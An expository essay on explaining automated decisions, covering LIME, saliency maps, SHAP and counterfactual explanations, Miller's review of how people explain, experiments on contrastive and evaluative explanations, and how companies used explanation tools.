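# What makes a good explanation of an automated decision, and whether after-the-fact explanations can be trusted

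## What it means to explain an automated decision

An automated decision is a decision about a person or case that software makes, or largely settles, from data. For example, a bank may reject a loan application based on a program's score, or a court may use a program to rate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system, and is often separate from the developer who built it. The affected person is the person the decision is about. Most of these systems use machine learning. A developer collects past cases with known outcomes, and a training procedure adjusts a mathematical function, called the model, until its outputs fit those outcomes. The finished model takes in facts about a new case, called inputs or features, and returns an output such as a probability of default.

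Explainable AI is the research field that tries to make such outputs understandable to people. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (Liao and Varshney, 2022) traces the name back about half a century, to the time of expert systems. Machine learning revived the field because many trained models are black boxes. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) uses that term both for functions too complicated for anyone to follow and for functions whose owners keep them secret. A simple points score is therefore a black box if the company selling it won't publish it, and a large neural network is still one even if its developer publishes every number in it.

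The Reserve Bank of India requires a lender that rejects a loan application to give the main reasons in writing. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, consider a bank whose credit model combines several hundred decision trees and ask what it could put in the letter. The bank can't quote a weight for each input, because the model has none. It could name the input that an approximation ranks as most important for this applicant, or a change that would have reversed the refusal. A loan officer could also write a plausible reason afterwards. People would ordinarily call all three explanations, though they answer different questions.

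### How it works, why it did this, and whether it was right

A regulator or developer may want what Liao and Varshney call a global explanation, an account of how a model works across all cases. For a black box, this is usually an approximation, such as a small decision tree trained to imitate the large model.

An affected person more often wants to know why the model gave one particular output. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, treats this kind of explanation as a causal answer to a why-question. He finds that people nearly always ask such questions with an alternative outcome in mind.

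Whether the decision was justified is a separate matter. In Miller's usage, a justification explains why a decision is good and need not describe the process that produced it. Darapaneni and colleagues recount a 2015 case in which Caruana and colleagues trained a readable model to predict deaths from pneumonia and found that it gave patients with asthma a *lower* risk. The pattern arose because hospitals had treated asthmatic patients aggressively. "Because she has asthma" would be a true account of why the model gave a patient a low score, but a terrible reason for sending her home. The loan officer's sentence, by contrast, may justify the refusal while having nothing to do with what the model computed.

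### Models people can read, and explanations added afterwards

Some models, which Rudin calls inherently interpretable, need no separate explanation because a person can follow the model itself. One of her examples is a points score for the risk that someone will be arrested within three years of release from prison. It adds a point for two or more prior arrests and a point for an age at release between 18 and 24, subtracts a point for an age of 40 or over, and has two further lines about prior arrests. A short table converts the total into a risk: 26.9 per cent for 0, 50.0 per cent for 1 and 73.1 per cent for 2. A 22-year-old with two or more prior arrests scores 2 if neither of the other arrest lines applies. Anyone can check the result by hand and see which facts the score ignores. A machine-learning algorithm chose the lines and the points, so a readable model need not be written by a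 person.

In post hoc explanation, a separate procedure produces an account of a finished model. Developers have practical reasons for using this approach. Liao and Varshney say that opaque models often perform better on a given dataset, take less human effort to prepare and are available ready-made. They add that an approximation can be good enough for some purposes, such as anticipating roughly what the model will do next. Rudin disputes the gain in accuracy, at least for tabular data with well-chosen features, and argues that post hoc explanations can mislead.

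An explanation can have high fidelity without being faithful. Fidelity is how often a simplified explanation model gives the same output as the model it explains. Faithfulness is whether the explanation correctly describes what the original model used, and how. Suppose a lender's model takes income as an input but not postcode. In a city where rich and poor live apart, an analyst could build a second model from postcodes alone that gives the same output as the lender's model for 95 applicants in 100, a fidelity of 95 per cent. Yet "the bank refused you because of where you live" would be false as a statement about the lender's model, even if it described the pattern of refusals quite well.

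Rudin also argues more generally that a post hoc explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the original model completely would be the original model, and the lender could use it instead of the black box. An explanation model that agrees with the original 90 per cent of the time is wrong for one person in ten, and that person has no way of knowing it. How much this matters depends on which cases the explanation gets wrong and what the reader does with it.

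Most after-the-fact explanations are feature attributions, which give each input a number for its contribution to the output. LIME, SHAP and saliency maps produce these numbers in different ways, while counterfactual explanations don't use them.

### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) presents LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), a method designed to work on any model. LIME therefore runs the model on many inputs and records the outputs, without using the model's internals.

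The procedure first divides the case into pieces that a person can recognise, such as the words of a message or patches of similar pixels in a photograph. It then makes many variants by removing pieces at random, and runs the model on each. It gives each variant a weight, which is large if the variant is close to the original and nearly zero if it is far away. Finally, it fits a small linear model, a weighted sum of a few pieces, to the outputs, so that errors on close variants count the most. The coefficients of that sum are the explanation. For data in columns, such as a loan application, Liao and Varshney describe the variants as copies with a little random noise added to the numbers.

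In symbols, let $f$ be the model, $x$ the case, $z$ a variant, $z'$ the list of ones and zeros recording which pieces $z$ still contains, and $g$ the small linear model. LIME looks for

$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g}\ \sum_{z,\,z'}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2+\Omega(g),\qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

Here $D$ is the distance between the variant and the original, $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight $\pi_x$ falls off with distance, and $\Omega$ penalizes complexity. For text, $\Omega$ rules out any $g$ that uses more than a fixed number of words.

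Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism". The classifier correctly labelled 94 per cent of the messages held back from training. For one message, LIME picked out the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class. The classifier had learnt a quirk of the collection that the accuracy figure alone did not reveal, so LIME's result is very useful to a developer looking for faults.

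Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation holds near one case and may fail elsewhere. If the model's output is highly non-linear even near that case, there may be no faithful linear explanation, so they suggest measuring how well $g$ fits the variants and showing the user the result. They also note that the choice of pieces limits what an explanation can express. If a model labels a photograph "retro" because of its sepia tint, no list of patches can show that.

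### Saliency maps

For images there is a faster linear approximation, because a neural network is a function that one can differentiate. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from an imaginary simple case. If the score for a class were a plain weighted sum of the pixels, the size of each weight would measure how much that pixel mattered. The score of a real network is nothing like a plain sum, but close to one particular image $I_0$ a linear approximation still works:

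$$S_c(I)\approx w^{T}I+b,\qquad w=\left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}.$$

$S_c(I)$ is the network's score for class $c$, say "pneumonia", on image $I$. The vector $w$ is the gradient of this score, which gives the rate at which the score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. Back-propagation, which also computes derivatives during training, computes all these rates in a single pass. The saliency map shows their absolute values, $M_{ij}=|w_{ij}|$ for the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$. For a colour image, Simonyan and colleagues take the largest absolute value among the colour channels.

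Bright spots on the map are the pixels where a tiny change would move the score the most. Because the map uses absolute values, it doesn't show whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the score. It also describes only very small changes, so a region can be essential to the output and still have a gradient near zero if the score has levelled off. Rudin points out that a map of where the network is sensitive doesn't show what the network does with that part of the image.

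### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint payoff fairly among the players. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) uses them in SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) to divide a model's output among its inputs.

The calculation starts from a baseline, in which none of the applicant's own facts are in place. It adds her inputs one at a time and credits each with the change in the output at the moment it enters. The credit depends on the order, since a high debt may matter only once a low income is already there. So the calculation runs through every possible order and averages. For input $i$ out of the full set $F$,

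$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\bigr].$$

$S$ runs over every set of the other inputs, $f(S)$ is the output when only the inputs in $S$ are in place, and the fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in $S$ come before $i$.

The method is appealing because Lundberg and Lee prove that it is the only additive attribution with three properties. The first, which they call local accuracy, is that the values always add up to the difference between the actual output and the baseline. The second is that a missing input gets zero. The third is that an input's value does not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are. LIME with its usual settings violates the first or third property.

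Leaving an input out is harder to define, because most models can't run with a blank. In SHAP, $f(S)$ is the model's expected output given the inputs in $S$, and the baseline is the average output over everyone. Exact computation is hard because thirty inputs already make more than a billion sets, so software estimates the values, often by assuming that the inputs are independent. That assumption can produce people who don't exist, such as a 19-year-old applicant with thirty years in the same job, and the model's output for them goes into the average. A simpler version fills the blanks from a single reference case that the user chooses.

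### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a slightly different case that would have had a different outcome. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the standard example, in which an applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that she would have got the loan with £45,000. Under the paper's definition, the explanation states that the model returned output $p$ because certain inputs had certain values, and that it would have returned $p'$ if those inputs had certain other values and everything else stayed the same. Ideally, the values change as little as possible.

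To find such a case, a program holds the model fixed and searches over inputs for

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\ \lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x').$$

The real applicant is $x$, the imagined one is $x'$ and the desired output is $y'$. The squared term penalises an imagined applicant who misses the desired output, and $d$ penalises distance from the real one. The program raises $\lambda$ step by step until the output is close enough to $y'$. For the distance, Wachter and colleagues propose adding up the changes, each in proportion to how widely that input varies among people:

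$$d(x,x')=\sum_{k}\frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}.$$

$\mathrm{MAD}_k$ is the median absolute deviation of input $k$, the distance from the median within which half the people fall. A sum of this form tends to favour solutions that change few inputs, and these are easier to state in a sentence.

The explanation a person receives depends on how the search measures distance. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score, then searched for changes that would bring each prediction to the average. One student's prediction was above average. Using ordinary squared distance, the search returned a hypothetical student with a grade average of −1.6, which is impossible. Using the distance described above, it kept the grade average at 3.7 and changed only the exam score, from 48 to 32.4.

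For the two Black students among the five whose results appear in the paper, the nearest counterfactual changed both race and exam score, which is evidence that the prediction depended on race. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show whether race mattered, because it shows only one way to reach the other outcome.

A major advantage of a counterfactual is that anyone with access to the model can check it by running the changed case. But it gives the affected person recourse, meaning something she can do to obtain a different decision, only if the change is within her power. The nearest counterfactual may require her to be a different age, so Wachter and colleagues recommend giving several that differ from one another. Their search also treats the inputs as independent, so it may propose a higher income without accounting for the change of job that would produce it.

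### Two lending rules with the same scores

A hypothetical lender considers only income and debt. One applicant has a low income and high debt, while a reference applicant has an acceptable income and acceptable debt. Under rule A, the lender approves an application only if both income and debt are acceptable. Under rule B, it approves if at least one of them is. Under either rule, it refuses the first applicant and approves the reference applicant. In this example, 1 means approval and 0 means refusal.

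The Shapley calculation starts from the reference applicant, whose output is 1, and adds the actual applicant's two faults one at a time. Under rule A, whichever fault is added first lowers the output to 0, and the second changes nothing. Under rule B, the first fault changes nothing because the other item is still in order, and the second lowers the output to 0.

| Order of entry | Rule A: low income | Rule A: high debt | Rule B: low income | Rule B: high debt |
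|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Debt, then income | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Average | −½ | −½ | −½ | −½ |

Under both rules, each input gets a value of −1/2. The two values add up to −1, which is the gap between refusal and approval, so the attribution has the local accuracy that the theorem guarantees.

The two rules have the same attribution but different counterfactuals, so the applicant needs different advice under each. Under rule A she has to fix both faults, and if she spends two years paying off her debt while her income stays low, the lender will refuse her again. Under rule B fixing either fault is enough, and effort on the other is wasted. Miller reports a distinction from psychology that fits the two rules well, between events with several causes that are each sufficient alone and events with several causes that are all necessary. Either fault is sufficient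 for a refusal under rule A, whereas both are necessary under rule B. Averaging over the orders removes this difference from the attribution.

The exact tie depends on using a single reference applicant. Suppose instead that the lender's applicants fall evenly into the four combinations of good and bad income and debt, and that the baseline is their average outcome, as in standard SHAP. Each input then gets −⅛ under rule A and −⅜ under rule B. LIME's coefficients also differ between the rules. With weights of 1, ½ and ¼ for variants with none, one or both of the faults fixed, they are −⅓ under rule A and −⅔ under rule B. This doesn't help the applicant much, because she receives only one pair of equal negative numbers. To work out from their size whether fixing one fault would be enough, she would need to know the baseline, the weights and a good deal about the other applicants.

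*Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) argues more broadly that importance weights are not enough to show whether and how inputs influence a decision. An input can have a large weight for a prediction but no effect on the decision. Suppose a lender refuses everyone whose estimated risk of default is above 50 per cent, and an old missed payment raises one applicant's estimate from 60 to 80 per cent. The missed payment will stand out in any attribution, but the lender would have refused the applicant even without it.

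The Shapley values are still correct. Liao and Varshney sort methods by the question each can be used to answer, with attributions for "why this output?" and counterfactuals for "how could it be different?" Whether an explanation is good therefore depends on the person as well as the model. To judge one, we need to know who asked, what they needed to do with the answer, what they got, and whether it was true of the model. The refused applicant needed to know what to change, and the two scores of −½ she got were true of the model but no use to her. A developer checking whether the model takes any account of debt would have found the answer in the same two scores.

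## A spider or a beetle: Miller's review of how people explain

The methods in the last section came mostly from computer scientists. Philosophers and psychologists had been studying explanation for much longer, and Miller thought that researchers in explainable AI were largely ignoring their work. His review, which appeared as a preprint in 2017 and in a journal in 2019, covers more than 250 publications on explanation. He wrote it because he thought researchers were relying on their own intuition about what makes a good explanation. In his view, the people who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what will help someone who doesn't.

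Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017) backed this charge with a count in *Explainable AI*. They took the 23 articles on a workshop's reading list, set aside one that was a survey of cognitive science, and judged 17 of the rest to be about explainable AI. They write that four of the 17 cited research on how people explain, though their table of results shows five. Only one had built its algorithm on that research. Four of the 17 tested their explanations on people, and three others were reviews or position papers with nothing to test. The paper's subtitle, *Beware of Inmates Running the Asylum*, borrows from a book by Alan Cooper about programmers who design software for themselves.

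The survey was a quick look at a short list of papers, as Miller and colleagues say. It also measures what researchers had read, which is at best a rough guide to whether their explanations are good. LIME, for example, scored zero for its use of social science, even though its inventors had run several experiments with people.

### A conversation about a spider

Throughout his review, Miller uses the example of an imaginary program that sorts pictures of arthropods for entomologists. He assumes the program is highly accurate and gives a simple table of the animals it has to tell apart.

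| Type | Legs | Stinger | Eyes | Compound eyes | Wings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 8 | no | 8 | no | 0 |
| Beetle | 6 | no | 2 | yes | 2 |
| Bee | 6 | yes | 5 | yes | 4 |
| Fly | 6 | no | 5 | yes | 2 |

A user asks why the program labelled image J a spider instead of a beetle. The program answers that the animal has eight legs, like a spider, whereas beetles have six. Because the user named an alternative, the program only has to find a difference between spiders and beetles. The table lists four differences (number of legs, number of eyes, type of eyes and wings), and the program mentions only the number of legs. The exchange illustrates two of Miller's findings, that explanations are contrastive and that people select a few causes out of many.

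The user then asks why the program inferred eight legs instead of six. This question has the same form as the earlier one, but the table does not answer it because it concerns how the program extracts legs from pixels. The program replies that it counted the legs and highlights them on the picture, which shows that an explanation does not have to be in words.

Next the user asks how the program knows that spiders have eight legs. The answer is that almost all the eight-legged animals in its training data were labelled "spider". To give this answer, the program needs a record of how it learnt, separate from how it classifies. A statistical answer is a little awkward given Miller's finding that people want causes, not statistics, though here the user did ask for evidence. The answer also gets the relationship backwards, since most eight-legged animals in a collection could be spiders even if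 half the spiders had lost a leg.

Finally the user objects that an octopus can have eight legs too, and asks why the program didn't choose that. The program replies that its only function is to classify arthropods. Because the user has brought in a fact from outside the table, the program has to respond to what she knows and expects. Miller calls explanation social in this sense. To hold such a conversation, a program must keep track of what it has already told the user and what she has probably worked out for herself.

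The entomologist presumably wants to know whether to accept the label, and most of the answers give her something to check. The example assumes that these answers are true of the classifier. But anyone could read "eight legs against six" off the table without running the program, and a real image classifier might have separated the two animals by their eyes or by the background of the photograph.

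Miller uses "explanation" for a cognitive process, its product and a social process. The cognitive process is working out the causes of an event and picking some of them. The product is the resulting answer, and the social process is the exchange through which another person comes to understand it. He complains that most explanation software finds causes, displays them and leaves the rest to the user. Psychologists call finding causes "attribution", a word that suits the output of LIME and SHAP well.

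Miller also sorts questions by the reasoning they need, adapting a scheme by Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie. A what-question, such as what else is probably true of this animal, needs only associations between facts. A how-question needs intervention, in which we change something, for example by covering two of the legs, and see whether the label stays the same. A why-question needs counterfactual reasoning, in which we undo what happened and simulate other causes. It is the hardest to answer because it also requires association and intervention.

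### Why this rather than that

The philosopher Peter Lipton calls the event that happened the "fact" and the alternative the questioner has in mind the "foil". Miller's example is the question "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" The answer "because she was hot" works well if the foil is leaving the door closed, but it's useless if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain that just as well.

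Lipton argued that to explain why P happened rather than Q, we must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of the case where Q did not happen. In the arthropod table, an animal's five eyes can explain why it is a fly rather than a beetle, since a beetle has two, but its six legs can't, since both have six. One advantage of this condition is that we can answer a contrastive question completely without knowing all the causes of the event.

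Miller reports an experiment by Chin-Parker and Cantelon that supports this account. They showed people robots from different categories, and asked some to describe the robots and others to explain why each belonged to its category. Those who explained mentioned fewer features overall than those who described, and concentrated on features that distinguished the categories.

A foil is an alternative outcome, such as approval of a loan, whereas the counterfactual cases in the last section are alternative inputs, such as a higher income. The distinction matters less for a refused applicant, whose foil is usually obvious, though even she may have others in mind. Van Bouwel and Weber distinguish contrasts within one object, between two objects and over time, so she might be asking why the bank refused her instead of approving her, why it refused her but approved her neighbour, or why it refused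 her this year after approving her last year. Van Bouwel and Weber also deny that every why-question has a foil, since someone who is merely curious may want the whole causal chain. This seems right, and it means Miller's "always" is too strong.

*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) gives a definition that a program can apply directly. A BDI agent is a program that chooses its actions from explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. Winikoff uses the foil to filter the full explanation, dropping any goal that the action and the foil share, along with the conditions for earlier steps, and keeping what mattered from the point where the two diverge.

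In his example, an agent fetches its own staff card so that it can get coffee from the kitchen. The full explanation has six parts, including that the agent wanted kitchen coffee, that a colleague called Ann was not in her office, and that it preferred kitchen coffee to coffee from the shop. To explain why it fetched its own card *instead of a colleague's*, the agent needs only two parts, that it had its own card and that it preferred using that one. Winikoff ran the procedure on 1,000 randomly generated plans. Once the full explanation had more than about ten parts, the contrastive one stayed roughly the same length as the full one grew.

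If the user doesn't name a foil, the program has to infer one. Winikoff keeps every part of the explanation that would be relevant to at least one possible foil. Miller suggests comparing the case with a normal one, so that a patient who asks why she was diagnosed with glaucoma learns how she differs from a typical person without it.

### A few causes out of many

Even an event in a short story can have dozens of causes. In an experiment that Miller describes, Kahneman and Tversky told participants about a Mr Jones who died when a truck hit his car. The truck driver was a teenager under the influence of drugs. In one version Mr Jones had taken an unusual route home, and in the other he had taken his normal route but left early. Participants imagined that they belonged to his family and completed a sentence beginning "If only". They tended to change the route in the first version and the departure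 time in the second. People asked to take the side of the truck driver's family more often changed something that the driver did.

People therefore look for what was abnormal, and where they look depends on whose side they are on. The same would probably happen with a refused loan. The bank might point to the applicant's unusually high debt, while the applicant might point to the stricter threshold the bank introduced last month, and both explanations could be true.

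Some causes also do more work than others. Chockler and Halpern define the responsibility of a cause for an outcome as

$$\frac{1}{N+1},$$

where $N$ is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before this cause settled the outcome by itself. This separates the two lending rules from the last section, which the Shapley values could not tell apart. Under rule A, which refuses anyone with either fault, raising the applicant's income changes nothing until she has also reduced her debt, so $N=1$ and her low income has a responsibility of ½. Under rule B, which refuses only people with both faults, raising her income is enough, so $N=0$ and the responsibility is 1. The same goes for her debt. She can read these numbers without knowing anything about other applicants: a 1 means that fixing this fault would be enough.

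Chockler and Halpern's formula also fits people's judgements fairly well. Gerstenberg and Lagnado had teams play a game in which each member counted the triangles in a picture, and the team won or lost based on the combined accuracy of the counts. Players then rated how responsible each member was for the result. Miller reports that the formula predicted these ratings better than either a simple counterfactual test or the size of each player's error.

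### Causes and probabilities

Miller says that "probabilities probably don't matter", by which he means two things that are worth keeping apart.

According to Miller, a statistical generalisation makes a poor explanation. He imagines a student who asks why she got 50 per cent in an exam. Telling her that most students got about 50 per cent won't satisfy her. Telling her why most students did badly would be better, and telling her what was wrong with her own answers would be better still. A bank that tells an applicant "most people with your score default" makes the same mistake as a teacher who gives the first answer.

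The other is that people don't simply prefer the most probable explanation. Read and Marcus-Newhall told participants about Cheryl, who had gained weight and suffered from fatigue and nausea. Participants preferred pregnancy as an explanation to a combination of too little exercise, mononucleosis and a stomach virus. Lombrozo pointed out that this could be sound reasoning about probability, since three causes together are less likely than one if each is about equally common. She therefore ran a similar experiment in which she told participants how common each disease was, and chose the figures so that the combination was more likely than the single cause. People still leaned towards the single cause, though less strongly, and the combination had to be a good deal more likely before they chose it.

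Lombrozo's experiment shows a bias toward simple explanations, which in a clinic could lead to the wrong diagnosis. Designers can learn from it what people will accept, and that may be as much a reason to guard against simple explanations as to supply them.

When a classifier has learnt that people with short credit histories default more often, that correlation is part of the cause of its output. "The model scored you lower because your credit history is short" can therefore be a causal explanation of the score even if a short history causes nobody to default. But an applicant could easily mistake it for a claim about why people fail to repay.

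### Fitting the answer to the listener

The psychologist Denis Hilton treats explanation as a kind of conversation, which should therefore follow the rules that the philosopher Paul Grice proposed for cooperative talk. Under these rules, speakers should say what they believe to be true, say as much as the listener needs and no more, keep to what is relevant, and be clear.

Miller cites an experiment by Slugoski and colleagues in which participants read a police report about George, whom the police had charged with assault after a school fight. Each participant then explained the assault to a partner, who was really one of the researchers. Some participants believed that the partner already knew about George's character, some that the partner knew the circumstances of the fight, and some that the partner knew neither. The participants adjusted their explanations to mention causes they thought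 the partner didn't know.

Saying too much can also do harm. Tetlock and Boettger asked people to predict the grades of a student who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. When they added irrelevant facts about the student, the predictions became less extreme in both cases. A letter that lists eleven true but minor factors might weaken the decisive one in the same way. In a later experiment, Tetlock and colleagues told participants that the facts had been picked at random, as a computer might pick them, and the effect disappeared. People had apparently assumed that whoever gave them the facts thought they were relevant. It isn't clear whether people assume the same about a list produced by software.

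Halpern and Pearl formalize the idea that an explanation should fit the listener. They represent what she knows as the set of situations she still considers possible, and define an explanation as a fact that rules out enough of them for her to identify the cause. For example, an applicant who knows her income but not the lender's rule needs to be told the rule, while a loan officer who knows the rule needs to be told the applicant's income.

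### From human conduct to classifiers

Nearly all the experiments in the review concern everyday events or human behaviour. Miller's main argument for applying their findings to machines rests on a film that Heider and Simmel made in 1944, in which two triangles and a circle move around a screen. Viewers described the shapes as having intentions, emotions and personalities. Miller reasons that if people do this with triangles, they will expect explanations of artificial agents in the same terms.

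People may well expect explanations in human terms, but such explanations would not necessarily be accurate. Winikoff's coffee-fetching agent has explicit goals to report. A credit model contains weights or decision trees, and nothing in it corresponds to wanting the applicant to fail. People tend to prefer intentional causes when they can find them, so an explanation in human terms could lead the applicant to see a motive where there is none.

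One of the few experiments in the review that involve a learning system provides some evidence against short, selective explanations. Kulesza and colleagues gave people song recommendations with explanations that varied in soundness (whether they were correct) and completeness (whether they covered all the causes). People understood the recommender best when the explanations were both sound and complete, though these took more effort. Completeness helped understanding more than soundness did, and people liked the sound but incomplete explanations least and asked more questions about them. Someone who uses a system every day and wants to correct it has good reason to want more than one or two causes. Miller's findings fit someone puzzled by a single case much better.

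### Whether the explanation has to be true

People prefer explanations that are simple, general and consistent with what they already believe. None of these qualities makes an explanation true, and Miller is not entirely consistent about how much truth matters. Following Hilton, he holds that a good explanation must be true, but that truth alone is not enough. For example, oxygen in the atmosphere is a known cause of the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, but a faulty seal is a much better explanation because everyone takes the oxygen for granted.

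A footnote weakens the requirement by counting as "true" any fact that the *listener* considers likely. Elsewhere Miller writes that if the aim is to win someone's trust, it may be better to give her a less likely explanation that convinces her more. He recognises that the explainer's aim then differs from hers, which is to understand the decision. A lender could misuse this advice, because an applicant who finds the reason convincing is less likely to complain.

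The argument is easier to defend for ordinary human explanation, where people often have to guess at causes and simplicity is a reasonable way to choose between guesses. Miller assumes that no guessing is needed when a program explains its own decision, because the causes are certain. That is plausible for an expert system that follows written rules, but LIME and similar methods only estimate what a black box is doing. If a bank has two possible explanations for a refusal and sends the applicant the simpler but less likely one, it has probably told her something false.

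Miller also recommends that a system keep a second, more abstract model of its own decision-making for use in explanations, and accepts that this model may be only an approximation. In other words, he recommends post hoc explanation. His findings can help us choose which of several faithful statements to give someone, but not check that the statements are faithful.

It is uncertain whether people notice the difference. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which clearly wrong explanations made people, especially non-experts, do worse at tasks they shared with an AI system. Those experiments measured task performance, so they don't show whether people understood the model any less.

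### Testing contrastive explanations on people

Winikoff tested his definition in a survey about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, with three scenarios for each. He randomly assigned participants to full explanations, contrastive explanations or none, and 104 remained after quality checks. Contrastive explanations produced more trust than full ones, with median ratings on a five-point scale of 3.5 against 3.0 for the robot and 3.67 against 3.17 for the drone. But when participants saw both side by side, they preferred the contrastive explanation in two scenarios and the full one in two others, and had no clear preference in the remaining two.

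One of the scenarios that favoured the full version shows how a contrastive explanation can use the wrong foil. The robot flipped a pancake with a spatula, and the explanation compared this with flipping it by throwing. The filter therefore removed the fact that the pancake was ready to flip. Anyone wondering why the robot was flipping it *now* got no answer, which Winikoff thinks is a plausible reason for the result.

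Neither kind of explanation produced significantly more trust than giving none. In two scenarios, people who saw no explanation were more confident that the system had acted correctly than people who saw the full one. Winikoff suspects that long or complicated explanations put people off. His survey measured only ratings, including people's ratings of their own understanding, so it doesn't show whether anyone could predict what the robot would do next.

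Ahn and Alikhani (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, compared six explanations that differed in their contrasts and in how much information they selected. People did not generally prefer the contrastive ones or find them easiest to understand, and the results depended on the person and the context. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) reports that counterfactuals giving a single alternative value did not significantly improve people's understanding of the model compared with a control group that saw no explanations, but those giving an interval did. This makes some sense, since a person who learns that £45,000 would have been enough still doesn't know what range of values around that figure would get the same answer.

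The strongest result in favour of contrast comes from Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*. They asked 628 people to choose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters such as Natalie, a retired 62-year-old who wanted to build muscle and become more flexible. Everyone did five tasks alone, then 14 in which most participants had help from a simulated AI system that was right 71.4 per cent of the time, and then five more alone.

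Some participants saw a one-sided explanation that listed everything in favour of the system's choice. Others saw a contrastive explanation, for which Buçinca and colleagues took the foil from a separate model trained to predict what lay people would choose. For Natalie it predicted resistance training, so these participants read that resistance training might build more muscle but pilates would do more for her flexibility. This is closer to what Miller had in mind than the usual technical approach, which uses whichever alternative is nearest for the model as the foil.

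On the final tasks, after adjusting for how well people had done at the start, the contrastive group got 47 per cent right, the one-sided group 39 per cent and a group that never had any help 32 per cent. A group given a randomly chosen foil got 41 per cent, though the difference between this and the 47 per cent with a predicted foil was only marginally significant. So anticipating what people would otherwise have thought seems to help them learn. They learnt how to choose exercises, but when the system was wrong, they followed its suggestion about 58 per cent of the time with either kind of explanation.

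### Evidence in place of a recommendation

If people follow wrong advice regardless of the explanation that comes with it, the advice itself may be part of the problem. Systems usually give a recommendation and then a justification for it. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Miller proposed an alternative called evaluative AI, in which the person considers several hypotheses and the system provides evidence for and against each, without necessarily recommending one.

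*Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) applies the idea to images of skin lesions. The tool finds features that a person can recognise and shows how each one counts for or against each diagnosis. It uses a measure called the weight of evidence. For a hypothesis $h$ and a piece of evidence $e$, the standard definition is

$$\mathrm{woe}(h:e)=\log\frac{P(e\mid h)}{P(e\mid \text{not } h)}.$$

Suppose an irregular border appears in 60 per cent of melanomas and 20 per cent of other lesions. Its weight is log (60/20), or about 1.1 in favour of melanoma. If an even colour appears in 10 per cent of melanomas and 40 per cent of other lesions, its weight is log (10/40), or about −1.4. A doctor looking at a lesion with both features then sees one piece of evidence for melanoma and one against, rather than only a recommendation.

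In *Towards the New XAI* (2024), Le, Miller and colleagues tested this approach on people. It led to more accurate decisions and less reliance on the system than either a recommendation or an explanation alone. It also slightly increased under-reliance, where people fail to use correct help, compared with the recommendation. Miller was one of the researchers, so independent tests would be valuable. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) adds that weighing evidence takes more mental effort, and that busy decision-makers may prefer a simple recommendation.

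The evidence still has to come from a model, and the weights given to that evidence can misrepresent the model as easily as any other post hoc explanation can. The proposal also suits some people much better than others. It leaves a real decision to a doctor who has time to think. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* acknowledges that recommendations may be best where an organisation makes decisions at scale, as a bank does with loans. A loan applicant has no hypotheses to weigh, because the bank has already decided, but she still wants to know why.

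## Who asks for explanations, and who gets them: evidence from companies

In a company, the developer and the deployer choose who sees an explanation, whereas researchers made that choice in the experiments on contrastive explanations. Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) studied how companies choose in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, interviewing about fifty people at about thirty organisations. They presented the paper at a conference in January 2020, so it describes practice at the end of the 2010s.

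About twenty of the people interviewed were data scientists in technology and finance whose teams did not yet use explanation tools. They hoped such tools would help them find out why a model did badly on certain inputs, notice when incoming data drifted from the training data, get models through internal audits and give customers reasons for decisions. The other thirty or so people, from about twenty organisations, described how their organisations had used explanations. Around half of these people were researchers or engineers and a third were executives.

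Explanations went mostly to the engineers who had built the models, and the engineers used them mostly for debugging. Bhatt and colleagues list eight selected uses, none of which gave the explanation to a person the decision was about. In five of them the explanation went to engineers, and in the other three it went to loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators.

One company was developing software to read drivers' facial expressions from video. Heat maps showed that its model for detecting raised cheeks was focusing on the mouth. People raise their cheeks when they smile, so the model had apparently learnt to detect smiles instead. Knowing this is useful to an engineer who has to fix the model, but the drivers never saw the maps.

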